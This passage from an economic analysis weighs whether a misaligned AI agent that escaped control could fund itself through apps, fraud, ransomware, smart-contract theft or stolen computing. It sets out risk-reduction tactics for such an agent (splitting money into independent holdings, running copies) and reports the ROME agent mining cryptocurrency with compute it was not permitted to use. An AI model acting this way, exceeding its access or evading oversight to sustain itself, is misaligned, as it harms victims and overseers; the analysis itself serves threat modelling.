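Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and can't tell which is right. The additional apps may be bad because their makers lack skill, in which case a more capable agent could do better. Or more apps may be competing for a limited amount of attention, so that even good apps would get fewer users each, as the sceptics predict. The data cover barely a year of agentic coding tools, so some of the new apps may still find users. The data also measure ratings and downloads, which are only a rough guide to income.

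If attention is limited, publishing apps works much like the raffle model of a contest, with each app as a ticket. Even an agent that produced good apps far more cheaply than its rivals could not earn more than the total customers were willing to spend on apps.

Attention may be less fixed in other markets. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. The average quality fell, but many of the extra books attracted small groups of readers, and the combined benefit was real. In a market like that, a new seller can earn something without taking customers from anyone else.

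Where attention is scarce, much of the profit is likely to go to whoever controls it. App stores decide which apps appear first in a search and, like other platforms, sell advertising. If thousands of agents can make equally good apps, they will bid against one another for advertising until it costs most of what a new customer is worth. An agent that already has a large audience can promote its next app for almost nothing, but one that has just escaped has to pay full price for advertising to reach its first customers.

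## Whether competition also erodes criminal income

Law-abiding companies can bid down the price of legal work such as translation, but they won't take up fraud just because it pays well. A commenter under *The Agentic Clusterfuck* suggested building an AI to take the easy money online before rogue agents could, but that AI would not run scams or extort people. An agent's potential income from crime therefore depends on how many others are willing to break the law and on what the agent loses if caught.

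### The price of getting caught

Economists usually treat punishment as a cost that an offender pays only some of the time. If a crime brings in revenue *R*, costs *C* to carry out, and carries a chance *p* of getting caught and losing *L*, then

expected profit = *R* − *C* − *pL*

Suppose a scheme brings in $10,000 a month, costs $3,000 and has a 5% monthly chance of discovery. A firm that would lose a $1 million business if discovered expects to lose $43,000 a month. A human criminal who regards prison as equivalent to losing $120,000 expects a profit of $1,000. An agent that can't go to prison and would lose only the $20,000 it owns expects a profit of $6,000.

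Human criminals would keep joining until revenue fell to $9,000 and they no longer gained anything, but the agent would still expect a $5,000 profit. This profit is the cost gap from the theory of price competition, with punishment as the cost. If other agents with equally little to lose joined in, they would push revenue down to $4,000, and none of them would expect a profit.

An agent that reinvests its income has more to lose each month. Suppose it earns 40% a month and has a 5% monthly chance of losing everything. Its chance of avoiding such a loss for a year is 0.95^12, or about 54%. If it does, $10,000 grows to about $567,000. Including the cases in which it ends up with nothing, the average is about $306,000.

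An agent that started with a millionth of all wealth and grew 40% a month would need about 41 months to own half, even if everyone else's wealth stood still, and it would have a 12% chance of lasting that long. The monthly risk of losing everything would probably also rise as the thefts grew and attracted more investigators. If it went above about 29%, the agent's average wealth would shrink even though it still earned 40% in every month it survived.

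### Copies and separate holdings

An agent can reduce its risk of ruin by dividing its money. Suppose it keeps ten equal holdings, each with an independent 5% chance of seizure every month, and evens them out monthly. It would lose one holding every two months on average, but it would have almost no chance of losing all ten at once. Its wealth would typically grow fairly steadily, by about 33% a month, or thirtyfold in a year. Keeping all the money in one holding would give about the same expected gain, but the agent would end the year with either 57 times its starting wealth or nothing.

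Having many holdings protects the agent only if their risks are independent. If one percentage point of the 5% monthly risk comes from events that hit every holding at once, such as a security company learning to recognise the agent's software, the agent has an 11% chance of losing everything within a year and about a one in three chance within 41 months.

An agent that commits crimes through many copies of itself is more likely to have at least one caught. If each of 100 copies has a 5% chance of getting caught each month, at least one will almost certainly be caught in any given month. If that copy's records lead investigators to the rest, the agent would have been safer with one copy. If they don't, a surviving copy can start again with whatever money is left, which a human criminal in prison cannot do.

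### Phishing as an overused commons

Criminals also compete with one another. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies the economics of overfishing to phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. Anyone can fish in an open sea, so boats keep arriving until the average boat earns no more than its crew could earn elsewhere. By then, the boats have depleted the stock so much that they catch less in total than a smaller fleet would. Phishers likewise draw on a limited pool of money held by people who can be fooled. Each theft shrinks the pool and often makes the victim more careful.

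In this invented example, phishing pays $40 an hour when hardly anyone does it, and hourly income falls by 40 cents for every 1,000 hours that phishers together work each month. The table compares phishing that anyone can enter with phishing controlled by a single group that keeps everyone else out.

| Who phishes | Cost per hour | Hours worked | Total stolen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | $10 | 75,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
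| Anyone | $4 | 90,000 | $360,000 | $0 |
| One group | $10 | 37,500 | $937,500 | $562,500 |
| One group | $4 | 45,000 | $990,000 | $810,000 |

With open entry, cheaper tools lead to more phishing and less money stolen. The first phisher to get the $4 tool makes $6 an hour, but only until the others get it. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said that the more automated phishing becomes, the lower the barrier to entry and the lower the return.

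In response to the objection that the law keeps people out of crime, Herley and Florêncio argued that illegality does not affect earnings as long as enough recruits are willing to take part. They pointed to low-level drug dealers, who earn little for dangerous work, and to a study of English privateers, who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625. Danger and poor information kept rivals away at first, but the excess profits disappeared within four years.

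Herley and Florêncio's evidence on phishers' incomes is much rougher than their theory. They estimated that about 305,000 Americans a year had an account compromised and multiplied this by a median loss of $200, which gives $61 million. Divided among the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in an underground market, this comes to about $540 each. They warned that their total could be off by a factor of two or more. They chose the median because a few exaggerated claims can distort the mean, but the median leaves out much of the money if the large losses were real. With the survey's mean loss of $886, the total would be about $270 million, or $2,400 per participant, which is still a poor income for a person.

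If the phishers in the second row of the table were AI agents, they would spend most of the $360,000 on computing. As with freelance work, they would control that computing even though they made no profit.

### What fraud and extortion bring in

Official figures show far more money in other kinds of fraud. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, up from $4.2 billion in 2020. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the 2025 total. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites a Federal Trade Commission figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams alone, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that scales the FBI's total up about sevenfold to allow for unreported crime. Herley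 and Florêncio distrusted extrapolations of this sort because they turn small errors in the data into very large ones.

Phishing fits their account fairly well. It produced 19% of the complaints to the FBI in 2025 but only 1% of the losses, although some thefts that begin with phishing probably appear in other categories. Investment fraud is very different, with an average reported loss of about $118,500. Most of this money goes to cryptocurrency scams, which the FBI attributes largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work.

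The fishing model is consistent with this growth. Open entry lowers the total only when the work is cheap enough to draw in too many people, and Herley and Florêncio allowed for cases where it is not. If the invented scam cost $30 an hour, because winning each victim's trust took a long time, criminals would put in 25,000 hours and steal $750,000. If the cost fell to $20, the total would rise to $1 million. AI that can hold long conversations cheaply might therefore increase the money lost to investment scams for some years before crowding reduced it.

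Business email compromise, METR's example of agent income, looks more crowded. Complaints rose by 15% between 2023 and 2025, but the average loss fell by 10%, leaving the total almost flat at $3.05 billion. An agent that took 5% of this would collect about $150 million a year, less than METR's figure of hundreds of millions, though the FBI counts only reported losses. If misaligned agents together took a tenth of the money lost to all fraud reported to the FBI and spent it on computing at $3,000 a month per copy, they could run about 49,000 copies.

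Ransomware, software that blocks access to a victim's data until the victim pays, has brought in less. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) lists about $1.1 billion in payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024, based on reports from financial institutions to the US Treasury. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, a figure it calls artificially low because many victims report no amount.

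For later payments, the best available figures come from the blockchain research company Chainalysis. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis counted about $820 million in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, while the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%. If Chainalysis traces more payments and the total reaches the $900 million it expects, the fall would be about 33%. Crowding could explain the fall, but so could better defences, or gangs claiming attacks they never carried out.

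The clearest sign of competition is in a market that supplies the gangs, where some hackers break into companies and sell the access to other criminals. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which the security firm that tracked it attributed to an oversupply of cheap access. The lower price would mainly benefit the buyers.

### A few large thefts

As in high-speed trading, a few criminals can earn very large sums even when the average income is low. If 1,000 thieves steal $10 million and one takes $8 million, the other 999 average about $2,000 each and would earn more in an ordinary job.

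Ransomware income is concentrated in roughly this way. FinCEN identified 267 variants (versions of the software, often named after the group behind them) in three years of reports. The ten most lucrative accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion total. They averaged $150 million each, while the remaining variants averaged about $2.3 million. The largest, ALPHV/BlackCat, was linked to $395 million. Several attackers may use the same variant and share the proceeds, so income per person was probably less unequal. However, counting by variant can also understate how concentrated income is among groups, since the ten include both Royal and BlackSuit, which the FBI treats as one group.

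An agent with many copies could make more attempts at a rare large theft than a human group could. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 copies making one attempt each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But every copy costs money to run, and rivals with as many copies would be searching for the same targets.

### The cost of finding flaws in smart contracts

Researchers have measured both the revenue and the cost of one kind of theft, stealing from smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so a flaw in one can be worth a definite sum. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic in 2025, had AI agents look for flaws in copies of real contracts, in a simulation that put no real money at risk.

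The agents examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or about 6% of the cost. A 5% chance of losing $5,000 would turn that profit into an expected loss of $32.

Other people found both flaws soon after the agents did. A thief discovered one independently and used it to take about $1,000 four days after the agents had found it. An anonymous hacker rescued the money at risk from the other and returned it to its owners. An agent beaten to either flaw would not have earned enough to cover its computing costs.

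The profits could change quickly as models improve. Xiao and colleagues found that the computing needed for a successful theft had fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search fell as much, exploiting the same two flaws would earn about three and a half times the cost of finding them. But rivals and defenders would save as much, and could check new contracts sooner.

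Tests on contracts that thieves had already robbed produced much larger sums, but they can't show whether such theft is profitable because the researchers knew in advance that every contract had a flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 took a simulated $3.7 million from 13 contracts, about $3.5 million of it from a single one. GPT-5 took only $1.12 million from that contract because it was less thorough in exploiting the flaw everywhere it occurred. A more capable agent can therefore earn three times as much from an opportunity its rivals have also noticed.

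A flaw's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated the flaw was. This suggests that several competent agents could often find a valuable flaw at about the same time. Anthropic later reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model outperformed every other model it tested on an updated version of the benchmark. The company expected such attacks to require less expertise as similar models spread. Until they do, an agent built on an unreleased model could profit from its lead.

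### Stolen computing

An agent can also make money in a lawful market by stealing what it needs to do the work, even where competition has removed the profit for everyone who pays for those inputs. The fugitive agent that lost 20 cents on every job when it competed with lawful firms would make nearly a dollar a job if it stole its computing.

An agent has already tried something like this. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes a 2026 paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, the team's agent, ROME, used computing power without permission to try to mine cryptocurrency, which involves using computers to compete for newly issued coins. Nobody had prompted it to. The attempt set off security alarms, and the team tightened its controls.

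Mining shows why free computing matters. Miners who pay for equipment and electricity keep joining until the coins barely cover their costs, so most newcomers make little profit. If a server that rents for $1.00 an hour produces 20 cents' worth of coins in that time, nobody would rent it for mining, but a thief would gain 20 cents an hour. Axios gives no figure for ROME's earnings, and because security staff noticed the theft, the incident shows only that an agent may attempt one.

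Owners have a strong reason to look for stolen computing because they pay the bill. If they discovered half of all stolen servers each month, an agent would have to steal 50 more every month to keep 100 running. Other thieves would target the same poorly guarded machines, and owners who found an intruder would improve their security. Easy targets could therefore become another overused commons. A commenter under *The Agentic Clusterfuck* thought that stolen machines would tip the balance towards self-sustaining agents, but also expected agents to deprive one another of resources if there were too many.

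### Criminal groups, states and defenders

The LessWrong commenter who expected firms to undercut a lone agent on price thought it couldn't escape competition by turning to crime either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would use their scale and connections to take over the illegal markets. The commenter also imagined governments running their own criminal AI models, partly to keep unlicensed ones out.

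States already compete for some of the income a fugitive agent might want. The FBI reports that North Korea sent thousands of people to get remote technology jobs under false pretences, and that their wages went to its weapons programme. An agent that sold its work under an invented identity would compete with these workers and face the checks that employers have introduced because of them. Criminals will probably adopt better AI as well. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton predicted that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents deliberately.

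It isn't clear that AI has yet made individual criminals richer. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares the average loss in these complaints with the average for all complaints of the same type.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Investment | $145,000 | $118,500 |
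| Technical support | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | $30,400 | $40,100 |

The differences go both ways, and the figure for business email compromise rests on only 135 complaints. Victims can report AI only if they notice it. The FBI also counts victims rather than offenders, so nobody can calculate income per offender from these data. Total losses from investment fraud rose by 89% between 2023 and 2025, almost entirely because there were more victims, while the average loss rose by only 3%. The increase in victims could mean more criminals or the same criminals each reaching more people, and AI would help with both. Cheating was not reliably profitable in the simulated vending markets, where rivals could cheat too.

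New competitors keep entering. The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants in 2025. But unskilled competitors may not reduce a capable agent's income much, and The Record reports that many of the smaller gangs use software so poorly designed that victims can recover their data without paying. A misaligned agent would lose much more income to one criminal group with an equally good model than to dozens of amateurs.

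Better defences reduce every thief's revenue, however many rivals there are. The share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But in a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, about the same as in earlier years, and attackers encrypted the data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier. The two sources count different groups of victims, so the improvement may be smaller than Chainalysis's figures suggest.

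Authorities also recover some of the money. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases and succeeded with $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. The frozen money was only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. A thief is likely to keep the proceeds if the victim reports the crime late or not at all.

Law enforcement has done more damage to the largest ransomware groups than competition has. US authorities disrupted ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Ransomware payments reported to FinCEN fell by about a third in 2024. By 2025, LockBit was seventh on the FBI's list of the most frequently reported variants, and ALPHV/BlackCat, the biggest earner of the previous three years, had dropped out of the top ten.
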